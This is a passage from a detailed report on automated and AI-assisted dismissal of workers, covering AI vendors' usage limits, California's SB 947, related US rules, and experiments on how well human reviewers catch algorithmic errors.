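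Protecting their reputations is another plausible reason for vendors to set these limits, since a story about a chatbot firing a pregnant worker would embarrass the company that made the chatbot. None of these companies says this outright. Goldman's remark about confidence comes closest, but she was talking about benefits to customers.

### Whether a vendor can detect a breach

The penalties could be serious for a business that depends on the software. Anthropic can warn a customer, or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Microsoft can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Salesforce treats a violation as a material breach of the customer's main contract. OpenAI can also cut off access, though customers may appeal. But there seems to be no public case of any of them penalising an employer for automating a dismissal.

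That may mean that breaches are rare, or that vendors deal with them privately or don't find them. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to detect misuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor use. Monitoring works best when the text itself is the problem, as with a request for help with a phishing email. A dismissal letter is usually lawful, and whether it breaks the policy depends on how the employer uses it.

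Suppose two warehouses each ask the same model for 100 dismissal letters a month. At one, a manager spends half an hour on each file and rejects 40 of the letters. At the other, a script emails all 100 within seconds. If both steps happen in the employers' own systems, the vendor receives the same requests from each and can't tell which employer is breaking the rules.

Agents could make some breaches easier to detect. If the vendor's own service runs the agent, its log may show that the agent recommended a dismissal at 14:02:10 and called the termination function at 14:02:13, which leaves no time for a review. But the function might only place the case in a queue for a manager, so the vendor would need to know how the employer's system handles the request. Even if an approval is recorded, the person who clicked the button may not have read the file.

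OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it dropped the requirement and said it would monitor for violations instead, according to the change history published with its policy. OpenAI would have learned from registration that a customer was building a tool for dismissals, but not whether a manager would read the files two years later.

The dismissed worker often has the best reason to report a breach, but she has little information to work with. Anthropic requires the employer to tell her that it used AI, but not that the model was Claude, so she may not know which company to complain to. Microsoft asks people reporting abuse to include, if possible, technical information that its service returned to the application, but she would have only her dismissal letter.

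## California's law on automated discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", has much the same aim as the vendors' usage policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Act forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the decision. The Act doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Unlike the EU's rule for delivery riders, it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

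### Which software and which workers

The Act defines an ADS as software that materially affects people and is based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It excludes databases, calculators, spam filters and "identity and access management tools", which control who can log in or open a door.

An Assembly analysis of the bill gives Ibrahim Diallo's case as an example of the problem and notes that he lost three weeks' pay, but the Act might not have helped him. The system that ended his contract acted on a lapsed record and issued no score or recommendation. The software that disabled his key card looks like access management, so the last exclusion above might cover it.

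Simple rules are also hard to classify. Under Amazon's rule in Baltimore, six warnings in a year led to a termination notice. An employer might call that rule a calculator because it only counts warnings. But the warnings came from software that compared each worker's output with a target, which is closer to data analytics.

The Act applies to private and public employers of any size, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out. It does not cover job applicants or independent contractors, but it defines "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a driver whom a platform misclassifies as a contractor might still have a claim to its protection.

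The law also does not define "disciplinary or termination decision". A layoff ends a job, so it probably counts as a termination. A worker who loses her best shifts because of a low score would have to argue that the employer was disciplining her.

However much a person is involved, an employer may not use an ADS to break employment or civil rights law, to infer a protected characteristic such as race or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. An earlier draft of the third ban had "or" instead of "and". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a product that identifies groups of workers likely to unionise. Under the final wording, an employer using such a product violates the third ban only if it also acts against those workers.

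### What primary reliance requires

Suppose the warehouse relies primarily on the worker's score of 82 to dismiss her. It then has these duties:

- It must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
- It may not use the score if it can't corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".
- When it tells her about the dismissal, it must give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an ADS and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also give her someone to contact and say that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.
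- If she asks, it must give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the software used.

The Act doesn't require the reviewer to have training, time or the authority to cancel the dismissal. But if a junior human resources assistant reviews the 82 and concludes that it is misleading, the employer can't use it, even if the site manager disagrees. The employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence, and the reviewer has no power to object that an accurate score is a poor reason to dismiss someone.

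The notice requirement also means that an employer must complete the human review before telling a worker she is dismissed. She must receive the notice at the same time as the news of her dismissal, and it must state that a human has already reviewed the decision.

The final text of the Act entitles employees only to a description of the data set behind a decision, although *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news report, said they could ask to review the data set itself. A description that listed the gaps in the warehouse worker's log would give her something to dispute, but one that said only "scanning activity" would tell her almost nothing. The Act gives her no right to an appeal, so the employer doesn't have to reconsider.

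### From the 2025 veto to the final text

State senator Jerry McNerney had tried once before, with SB 7. According to California Employment Law Report's *New 2026 Employment Law Requirements in California* (2025), that bill would have required employers to notify workers before and after using an ADS in employment decisions. It too would have banned employers from relying solely on an ADS for adverse actions and required human review. According to the National Law Review, it would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors as well as employees.

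Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He also objected to its ban on using customer ratings as an automated decision system's main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good staff. He wanted to see how the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding legislation. But he signed SB 947 before anyone could have assessed the regulations on automated decisions, which don't take effect until January 2027.

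McNerney left the advance notices and the notices to job applicants out of SB 947. But business groups complained that the new bill undid many of the concessions in SB 7. The bill also added a duty to investigate, which SB 7 hadn't contained. Legislators narrowed the bill during 2026.

| Subject | Earlier drafts in 2026 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
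| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Human review | An independent investigation | Corroboration |
| Worker's access | A copy of 12 months of her data, with the corroborating evidence | A description of her data |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned if the employer meant to use it in employment decisions | No general ban |
| Lawsuits | Workers could sue for damages | The state and public prosecutors enforce |

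An amendment on 16 June removed private lawsuits, and the other changes in the table came on 21 August. One August amendment helped workers. Once someone has shown that an employer used an ADS to make a decision, the employer must now prove that it didn't rely primarily on the ADS or that it complied with the Act.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that it would prevent "the outsourcing of decisions that impact workers' lives to machines". The unions were also worried about predictions, and told legislators that Teramind, which sells monitoring software, offers algorithms that can flag a worker as a fraud risk because of her debts or spending habits. The ban on predictions would probably have covered such algorithms, but it is no longer in the Act.

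The California Chamber of Commerce, leading a coalition of business groups, said that the bill would raise costs, expose small employers to litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Its most specific objection was that where supervisors can't watch everyone, software may provide the only record of what happened, so an employer that had to corroborate every output independently could never act on that record. The Chamber also wanted companies to be able to cut off a contractor immediately for suspected fraud.

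The August amendments largely met both concerns, but the Chamber still opposed the bill. So did cities and counties, which said that union contracts already let public employees appeal and that the state was giving local governments another duty without the money for it. The final votes were 53–14 in the Assembly and 28–10 in the Senate, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

### Whether a score's own data can corroborate it

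Published accounts of the Act differ on what the reviewer must look at. CDF Labor Law says a manager "will need to" review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The National Law Review says the reviewer may use either the information underlying the output or other supporting information.

The National Law Review is right. The Act requires the reviewer to use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, which "may include" evaluations, files and interviews. A reviewer can therefore comply by looking only at the scanner log.

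The amendments support this reading. The draft that the Assembly Judiciary Committee analyzed in June required an independent investigation, and the committee's analysis said that an employer would need "some other piece of evidence" besides the output. The August amendment deleted the words requiring this investigation and added the permission to use the underlying data.

A court could still require some effort from the manager. The 82 is an output, so a manager who only rereads it hasn't looked at the data behind it. "Corroborate" also suggests she must check whether the data supports the conclusion. If the log shows the software counted a colleague's pauses as this worker's, she should find the mistake. But a gap caused by a broken scanner would still look like idle time in the log.

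The law is less clear about what the reviewer has to corroborate. One provision refers to "the decision", while the next one and the notice refer to the output. Checking the output might mean confirming that the worker really scored 82. Corroborating the decision should mean finding support for dismissing her, which is harder if she had worked well for ten years before three bad weeks.

The difference is greatest for predictions. Suppose software flags a cashier as likely to steal because she has large debts, and the reviewer confirms the debts. The data is accurate, but it isn't evidence that she has stolen anything. An employer that dismissed her on this basis would be relying on a very weak reading of "corroborate", though the Act doesn't expressly rule it out.

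### Sole and primary reliance in the five arrangements

Arrangement E is the clearest case of sole reliance, because the software sends the dismissal letter before anyone sees it. The ban would apply to almost nothing if an employer could avoid it by arguing that a person chose the threshold of 85.

Under D, if the manager never opens the file, the employer has probably relied solely on the software. If he reads the scanner log and deliberately lets the letter go out, the employer has probably relied primarily on the software, and it must be able to show that he corroborated the decision.

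Under C, a manager signs the letter, and the Act doesn't specify whether the signature alone turns sole reliance into primary reliance. The Judiciary Committee thought a human will necessarily interpret the output unless the software can dismiss people automatically. The committee had difficulty imagining a supervisor acting on the output without considering what she knew about the worker. On that view, "solely" covers little beyond E and the unread letters under D.

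The committee's assumption seems too generous to employers that handle dismissals in bulk. A regional manager who signs 200 letters in an afternoon may never have met any of the workers. She adds only her signature, so the employer seems to have relied solely on the software. The employer would probably break the Act anyway, since even an employer that relies primarily on software must have someone corroborate the decision.

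Under B, the software only flags the worker, and under A it only displays the worker's score. In both cases, how heavily the manager relies on the software depends on what she does next. If she investigates and finds that the worker falsified records, the flag only started the inquiry. If she dismisses the worker because the dashboard shows 82, whether by choice or because the staff handbook requires it, she may have relied on the score as heavily as under E.

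"Primarily" is hard to apply even when the employer is open about its method. If the employer gives the score a weight of 40%, attendance 30% and the supervisor's rating 30%, the score counts for more than either other factor but less than the two together. The Act doesn't specify whether "primarily" means more than any other factor or more than half.

Asking whether a score of 86 would have saved the worker's job doesn't settle whether the employer relied primarily on the score, because a minor factor can also decide a close case. Suppose the employer dismisses anyone whose weighted total is below 70, and the score counts for 10% of that total. A worker with a total of 69.8 would have kept her job with four more points on her score, but it would be odd to say the employer relied primarily on it.

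An employer that is unsure whether it relied primarily on the software could treat every case as if it did. This would add little work if it already reviewed its dismissals. But an employer that decides it didn't rely primarily on the software doesn't have to send a notice, and a worker who gets no notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

### A timecard flag during protected leave

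Suppose an employer approves a worker's three weeks of legally protected medical leave. The approval is in her personnel file, but nobody entered it in the timekeeping system. The system finds 15 shifts without a clock-in, classifies her as having abandoned her job and recommends dismissal.

If the software dismissed her automatically, the employer would have relied solely on it. If a manager instead opens the timecard, sees 15 blank days and signs the letter, the employer could say that the manager corroborated the recommendation with the data behind it. The blank days are real, and the manager never concluded that the output was misleading, because he didn't know about the leave.

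Checking her personnel file would have prevented the mistake. The Act mentions personnel files as a possible source but doesn't require him to check one. The independent investigation in the earlier drafts would have given her a better argument that he should have checked hers.

She has stronger protection elsewhere in the Act. An employer may not use an ADS to violate employment law, however much or little it relies on the system. If dismissing her for these absences breaks the law on leave, using the software to do it also breaks SB 947. The Meta workers make a similar argument under other laws, saying that software penalised them for taking leave.

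The employer might argue that it used the software to count absences, not to break any law. It could also argue that a system that only lists missed shifts is a database and falls outside the Act, but that is less convincing here because the system also classified her and recommended dismissal. Either way, she can still rely on leave law.

### Penalties, enforcement and union contracts

An employer that breaks the Act owes a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Amazon dismissed about 300 people for productivity in Baltimore in a year. If an employer unlawfully dismissed that many people, and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $150,000. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a missing notice might count as a further violation in each case.

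Besides the penalty, the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, can order temporary relief while a case is pending, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies. In court, the commissioner or a public prosecutor can also ask for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

But someone has to bring the case, and the final Act says that the commissioner "may" enforce it, where earlier drafts said "shall". Before the August amendments, her office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating 285 more cases would cost about $5.1 million annually. If both figures had been right, it would have investigated about 7% of the complaints. The Judiciary Committee expected officials to pursue only the most egregious violations.

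A drafting slip may also cause trouble. The provision that shifts the burden of proof applies once someone shows that an ADS was used to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Legislators removed deactivation from the rest of the Act and apparently forgot it here. An employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift for a dismissal that wasn't disciplinary, such as a layoff, but a court would probably reject this because the same sentence also mentions a "termination decision".

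A union can give up the Act's protections for the workers it represents. Its contract with the employer must waive the Act explicitly, set out pay and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The Act doesn't say how much protection is enough. A union might get a better rule in exchange, such as a hearing before every dismissal, or the employer might offer only a vague promise of human oversight and a pay rise.

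### How other American rules define human involvement

The privacy regulations that Newsom cited in his veto come from the California Privacy Protection Agency. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* called them the critical rules for employers. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, including a dismissal, must notify the person beforehand and give her information about it on request. It must also let her opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer or meets certain other conditions.

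These regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define human involvement more fully than SB 947 does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who signs 200 letters without reading them doesn't meet this standard, nor does an assistant who can only check the arithmetic.

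A careful review can therefore take an employer outside the privacy regulations but leave it under SB 947. Suppose a trained manager spends half an hour on the warehouse worker's file and has the authority to keep her on, but dismisses her mainly because of her score of 82. The manager's review meets the privacy agency's definition of human involvement. But the employer still relied primarily on the score, so it owes her the notice required by SB 947. The Assembly Appropriations Committee found it unclear how the two sets of rules would interact.

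New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit and advance notice before an employer uses certain tools to screen people for jobs or promotions, but it doesn't cover dismissals. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion if its output is the only factor, weighs more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions that people reached on other grounds.

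By that test, a score weighted at 40% against two factors at 30% each would count. California could have used this wording to define "primarily", and a judge might still find it useful. But the test is hard to apply when managers don't assign weights, and many don't. A manager who considered several factors may not know how much the score influenced her, and her employer has a reason to say it influenced her less than the other factors did.

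The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act set a lower threshold. It applied if an AI system's output assisted an important decision and was capable of altering the result. A score weighted at 10% could meet that test, and nobody would have to work out which factor was the main one.

### Related bills

Newsom signed two other workplace bills in the same session. AB 1883 bans the use of AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires an employer to disclose to workers when automation has caused a mass layoff, but not whether software chose which of them to dismiss.

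AB 1898, which would have required employers to notify workers before using AI for employment decisions, stalled in an Assembly committee. A broader bill, AB 1018, would have regulated the companies that develop decision systems as well as those that use them. The Senate moved AB 1018 to its inactive file.

SB 947 allows California cities and counties to give employees more protection, so one of them could restore the independent investigation locally. Fisher Phillips named Massachusetts as a state that might pass a similar law.

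## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct the machine

California's law and the vendors' policies rely on a reviewer who notices when the software is wrong. Most of the research on how well people do this concerns hiring or lending, and some concerns judges who set bail. No published experiment seems to have had managers review software's recommendations to dismiss people. The closest studies had managers rate workers' performance or check documents for mistakes.

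### Screening applicants with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants in the United States screen applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants saw five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group, picking two from it and one from the other.

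Participants first chose candidates without any AI, then did three more rounds with AI recommendations, which the researchers simulated so that they could control the bias. In the severe version, the AI recommended only candidates from one group. In the moderate version, it favoured either white candidates or the other group, about as often as real language models favoured white candidates when the researchers had them screen résumés. The table gives the results for the higher-paid jobs.

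| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. For the lower-paid jobs, they followed the severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time.

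Moderate bias is hard to notice from a single shortlist, because a recommendation to interview two white candidates looks reasonable if both are qualified. The bias only becomes visible over many shortlists, and each participant saw just one shortlist of this kind. A manager who reviews dismissals one at a time has much the same difficulty noticing bias.

The AI only ever recommended one of the four equally good candidates, never the unqualified one, so following it never meant choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a biased AI when choosing between equally good candidates, but not that they would accept a recommendation that the file in front of them contradicts. Some participants weren't reading closely and chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the rounds, which the researchers discarded.

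Starting with an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to detect unconscious associations, may have reduced participants' bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among those who took the test first. The paper itself describes only a trend, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

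In a hiring experiment, an AI influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for higher-paid jobs, these participants became much less likely to favour white candidates. Experience of hiring made no clear difference. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem.

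### Professionals who distrusted fair and unfair advice equally

For an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They had already asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

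About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the advice, and nobody followed it very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

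But the advice still influenced the overall results. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, which favoured men, they discriminated against women.

People can override an AI often and still pass on its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up. Suppose a manager makes 1,000 choices between a man and an equally good woman, and without advice would choose 500 of each. If an AI always recommends the man and changes the manager's mind in only 50 of those cases, she ends up with 550 men and 450 women. An auditor would find that she had rejected the AI's advice 450 times and might conclude that she was judging independently.

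The two studies differ in too many ways to establish why the American participants followed the AI so much more closely. They may have had little else to go on because the applicants in their experiment were equally qualified, while the European participants were professionals with their own ideas about what makes a good applicant.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

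### Performance ratings and planted errors

In the experiment closest to workplace discipline, 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm's score for customer relationships. They were less willing to use the algorithm when it rated the employee poorly. Lin, Cheng and Humphreys published the study as "Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell", and UNSW BusinessThink describes it in *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*

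This kind of reluctance could protect a worker whose low score is wrong. It could also protect a worker the manager likes, even if the low score is accurate, while a less popular colleague with the same score gets a warning.

Managers in another experiment also didn't simply adopt the machine's harsher judgment. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people worked in the video game Minecraft while human or AI managers rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced. Human managers who received an AI recommendation before each rating paid workers about as much as human managers without one, whereas the AI managers paid less. But nobody in either study risked losing a real job, and a manager under pressure to cut costs might be less generous.

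In a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers notice mistakes in a draft. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers up to 20 minutes to check five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, containing planted errors. The managers scored about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their corrections that were right. A manager who caught half the errors, and half of whose corrections were right, would score 0.5.

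The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had. On average, the label made no detectable difference. Poor checking may therefore have less to do with AI than with how people check any colleague's draft. If so, having a second manager check the first one's letters might not be much safer.

The label did matter in companies that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Managers there scored about 16% lower when they thought the author was an AI employee rather than an AI tool, and they took less personal responsibility for the documents. This finding comes from a minority of the sample, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

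### What has changed since Green's survey

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, concluded that the vast majority of research showed people couldn't reliably oversee government algorithms. He also argued that policies requiring this oversight do harm, because they create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the algorithms' mistakes.

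Newer studies support Green's doubts about reviewers, but they don't suggest that reviewers mostly agree with the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports frequent overrides in several studies, including one from 2025, although judges in one trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time. The review also describes a laboratory study from 2019, before Green's survey, in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Outside the courts, IESE Business School mentions a consumer electronics firm whose managers overrode more than 80% of their software's recommendations.

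The more important question is whether people override the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

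That minority shows that people can correct an algorithm, even if most don't. An employer would have to find out which of its managers belong to that group, and it probably can't tell from their seniority or confidence.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either purely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. We know much more about what participants do in a 20-minute online study than about what a warehouse manager does with a real employee's file.

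### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias can make a reviewer perform worse than she would without help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. They would presumably have judged some of those cases correctly without it.

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but a dismissed worker would struggle to prove that it affected the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people often disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now. After dismissing the worker who scored 82, a manager can always claim that she would have done so anyway.

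Reviewers also often have too little time. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé because real recruiters work at a similar speed. They didn't test longer periods, so we can't tell how much the time limit contributed to their results. But a manager with 100 dismissal letters and four free hours has less than two and a half minutes for each, which isn't long enough to phone the worker and ask what happened.

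More time wouldn't help a reviewer who, like Uber's team in Kraków, has no information beyond the records that the software has already processed.

Reviewers also rarely learn from their mistakes, as the European professionals complained. ESMT Berlin (2023) describes a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine and learns from the outcomes how good it is. The supervisor trusts the machine more each time she follows a recommendation that proves correct.

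Decisions about dismissal produce lopsided feedback. If a manager keeps a worker whom the software flagged for theft, and the worker steals again, the company will probably find out. If she dismisses an innocent worker, the company may never discover the mistake. A manager who makes both mistakes equally often will mostly hear about the people she should have dismissed, and may conclude that she should trust the software more.

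Reviewers can also be penalized for disagreeing with the machine. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which managers awarded bonuses to people who could either follow an AI's advice or use their own judgment. The managers gave smaller bonuses to people who departed from the advice, even when those people had made the better decision.

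*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a theory of why a recommendation has this effect. The decision-maker treats the recommendation as the default, so departing from it has a downside of its own. For example, a doctor who ignores the recommended treatment may fear being blamed if the patient gets worse.

Albright studied bail decisions by judges who had the same algorithmic predictions throughout, while the use of recommendations based on those predictions changed. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50%, although they gave the judges no new information about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge when the recommendation supported the decision.

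An employer could therefore change how many people its managers dismiss by changing what the screen shows, without changing the scoring model. A manager who sees only a score of 82 has to justify a dismissal herself. If the screen also shows "recommended action: dismiss", she has the same information about the worker but now has to justify keeping them.

### How many innocent workers remain after review

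Suppose an employer of 10,000 people uses software to detect false timesheets, and 1% of its workers have submitted one. The software catches 95% of those workers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It sounds accurate, but most of the people it flags are innocent:

- 100 workers broke the rule, and the software flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 didn't, and it flags 198 of those.
- So it flags 293 people, of whom 198, or about 68%, are innocent.

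This happens because innocent workers far outnumber guilty ones, so the software flags more innocent workers than guilty ones even though its error rate is low and its detection rate is high. If 10% of the workforce had submitted false timesheets, the same software would flag 950 guilty workers and 180 innocent ones, so only 16% of those flagged would be innocent. A manager who knows only that the software "catches 95% of offenders" could easily assume that a flagged worker is 95% likely to be guilty.

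The next table compares three ways of handling the 293 flags. It assumes that the reviewer upholds all 95 correct ones.

| Review | Wrong flags reversed | Innocent workers dismissed | Innocent share of those dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 198 | 68% |
| Reverses 30% of wrong flags | 59 | 139 | 59% |
| Reverses 90% of wrong flags | 178 | 20 | 17% |

With the weaker reviewer, most of the people who lose their jobs are still innocent, even though the reviewer considers every case the software flagged and saves 59 people. The stronger reviewer saves many more, but 20 innocent people still lose their jobs. Neither reviewer can catch the five guilty workers the software missed, because reviewers never see their files.

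Reviewing the 293 files takes just under 15 hours at 3 minutes a case, and about 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks, at 45 minutes. Nobody has measured how accuracy in dismissal cases depends on time, but suppose the quick review reverses 30% of the wrong flags and the slow one reverses 90%. The employer then spends 205 more hours to save 119 more innocent people from dismissal, or about an hour and three-quarters per person.

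A reviewer who reverses flags at random helps much less. If she reverses 30% of them, she upholds about 139 wrong flags and 66 correct ones, so 68% of the people she dismisses are innocent, the same share as with no review. According to the bail study, most judges' overrides were about as useful as random ones.

### Designs that may help

A manager can record her own judgment before she sees the software's. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), participants classified images, then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could change their answers. The researchers chose this order so they could identify the AI's effect. Dated drafts of Meta's layoff lists would be useful evidence for the same reason.

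That is a good reason for employers to use the same order, but it doesn't prove that people who judge first make better decisions. They could still abandon a correct answer when the advice contradicts it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing reviewers with and without AI advice, and measuring how long they take, how often they correct the system and how serious their errors are.

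Judging first is also harder with dismissals, because the manager knows that the software has flagged anyone whose file she receives. An employer could hide which workers were flagged by mixing in the files of workers who weren't. Adding one such file for every flagged worker would double the number the manager had to read, and she would have to decide from the evidence which workers had a case to answer.

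The evidence is better for giving reviewers direct access to the source documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers an experiment in which people checked whether creditors had met the legal requirements to win a case by default, which can happen when the person they sue doesn't respond. When an AI assistant gave the reviewers citations to the case documents, their accuracy improved by 6% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt balance.

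Encouragingly, this suggests that careful review needn't always take longer. For the warehouse worker, a similar tool could link each gap in her scanner log to the scanner's maintenance records and her leave approvals. The manager would still have to ask her about anything the documents don't record.

Employers can also audit how often reviewers override the software, but that rate alone is a poor measure of whether they correct its mistakes. In the timesheet example, the reviewer who reverses 90% of the wrong flags overrides about 61% of all 293 flags and dismisses about 115 people, about 20 of them innocent. A reviewer who overrode the same share at random would also dismiss about 115 people, but about 78 of them would be innocent.

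An auditor has to reinvestigate some cases to tell the two reviewers apart. In a random sample of 50 dismissals, the auditor should find about 9 innocent people among the first reviewer's cases and 34 among the second's. Ideally, the auditor would do this before the dismissals take effect.

An employer can test reviewers more cheaply by planting cases whose answers it already knows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases to train reviewers, and ensuring that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers. If an employer plants ten false flags each month, a reviewer who reverses 30% of wrong flags should catch about three, and one who reverses 90% should catch about nine. The employer also has to plant some genuine violations, since a reviewer who reverses every flag would catch all ten false ones.

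## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision-maker

Most reviewers in these experiments missed many of the software's mistakes, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to require a human decision-maker. Supporters of the requirement have other reasons, some of which would hold even if the person were less accurate than the software. They want a person to decide on each adverse action before the employer takes it, not merely sign it.

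### Facts that the rule leaves out

An employer writes a dismissal rule before it knows which workers the rule will apply to. Some of them will have a good reason not to be dismissed that the rule doesn't mention. A person should review each case before the employer acts, because otherwise the employer won't discover that reason in time.

Cases under American disability law show that a fixed rule can cause trouble without AI. The retailer Sears dismissed people who had spent 12 months on leave after an injury at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued, alleging that Sears did this automatically instead of determining case by case whether a reasonable accommodation might let them return (McGuireWoods, *EEOC Bears Down on Inflexible Leave of Absence Policies*, 2009). Sears agreed to pay $6.2 million but admitted no guilt (Workforce, *Sears Settles Discrimination Lawsuit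 for $6.2 Million*, 2009). The settlement covered 235 employees (Weintraub, *$6.2 Million Settlement in EEOC Complaint Against Sears, Roebuck & Co*, 2010), an average of about $26,000 each. PLANSPONSOR reported an EEOC lawyer's remark that some of them learned of their dismissal when a Sears store rejected their discount cards, much as Ibrahim Diallo learned of his from a key card.

Two months after the Sears settlement, JPMorgan Chase settled similar allegations for $2.2 million, to be shared among 222 people. The EEOC said that Bank One, which later merged with Chase, had dismissed employees at the end of six-month medical leaves without first checking whether it could accommodate them. In a case against UPS, an employee had allegedly asked for only two more weeks of leave to adjust her medication. An employer that applies a fixed limit treats her the same as an employee who will never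 be able to return.

But having a person make the decision may not be enough. John Bava, a Sears technician, fell at work in April 2001. According to the EEOC, within three months he asked to move to either of two less physical jobs for which he was qualified. Sears refused, presumably after someone had considered his requests. It later dismissed him under its leave policy, but a manager who had already turned him down twice might well have dismissed him too.

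An employer could also improve the rule by exempting anyone with an open accommodation request, and then no one would have to read the other files. The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes this objection more generally in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that if a tool leaves out a relevant fact, its owner should add it, because correcting one case at a time leaves the flaw in place for everyone else.

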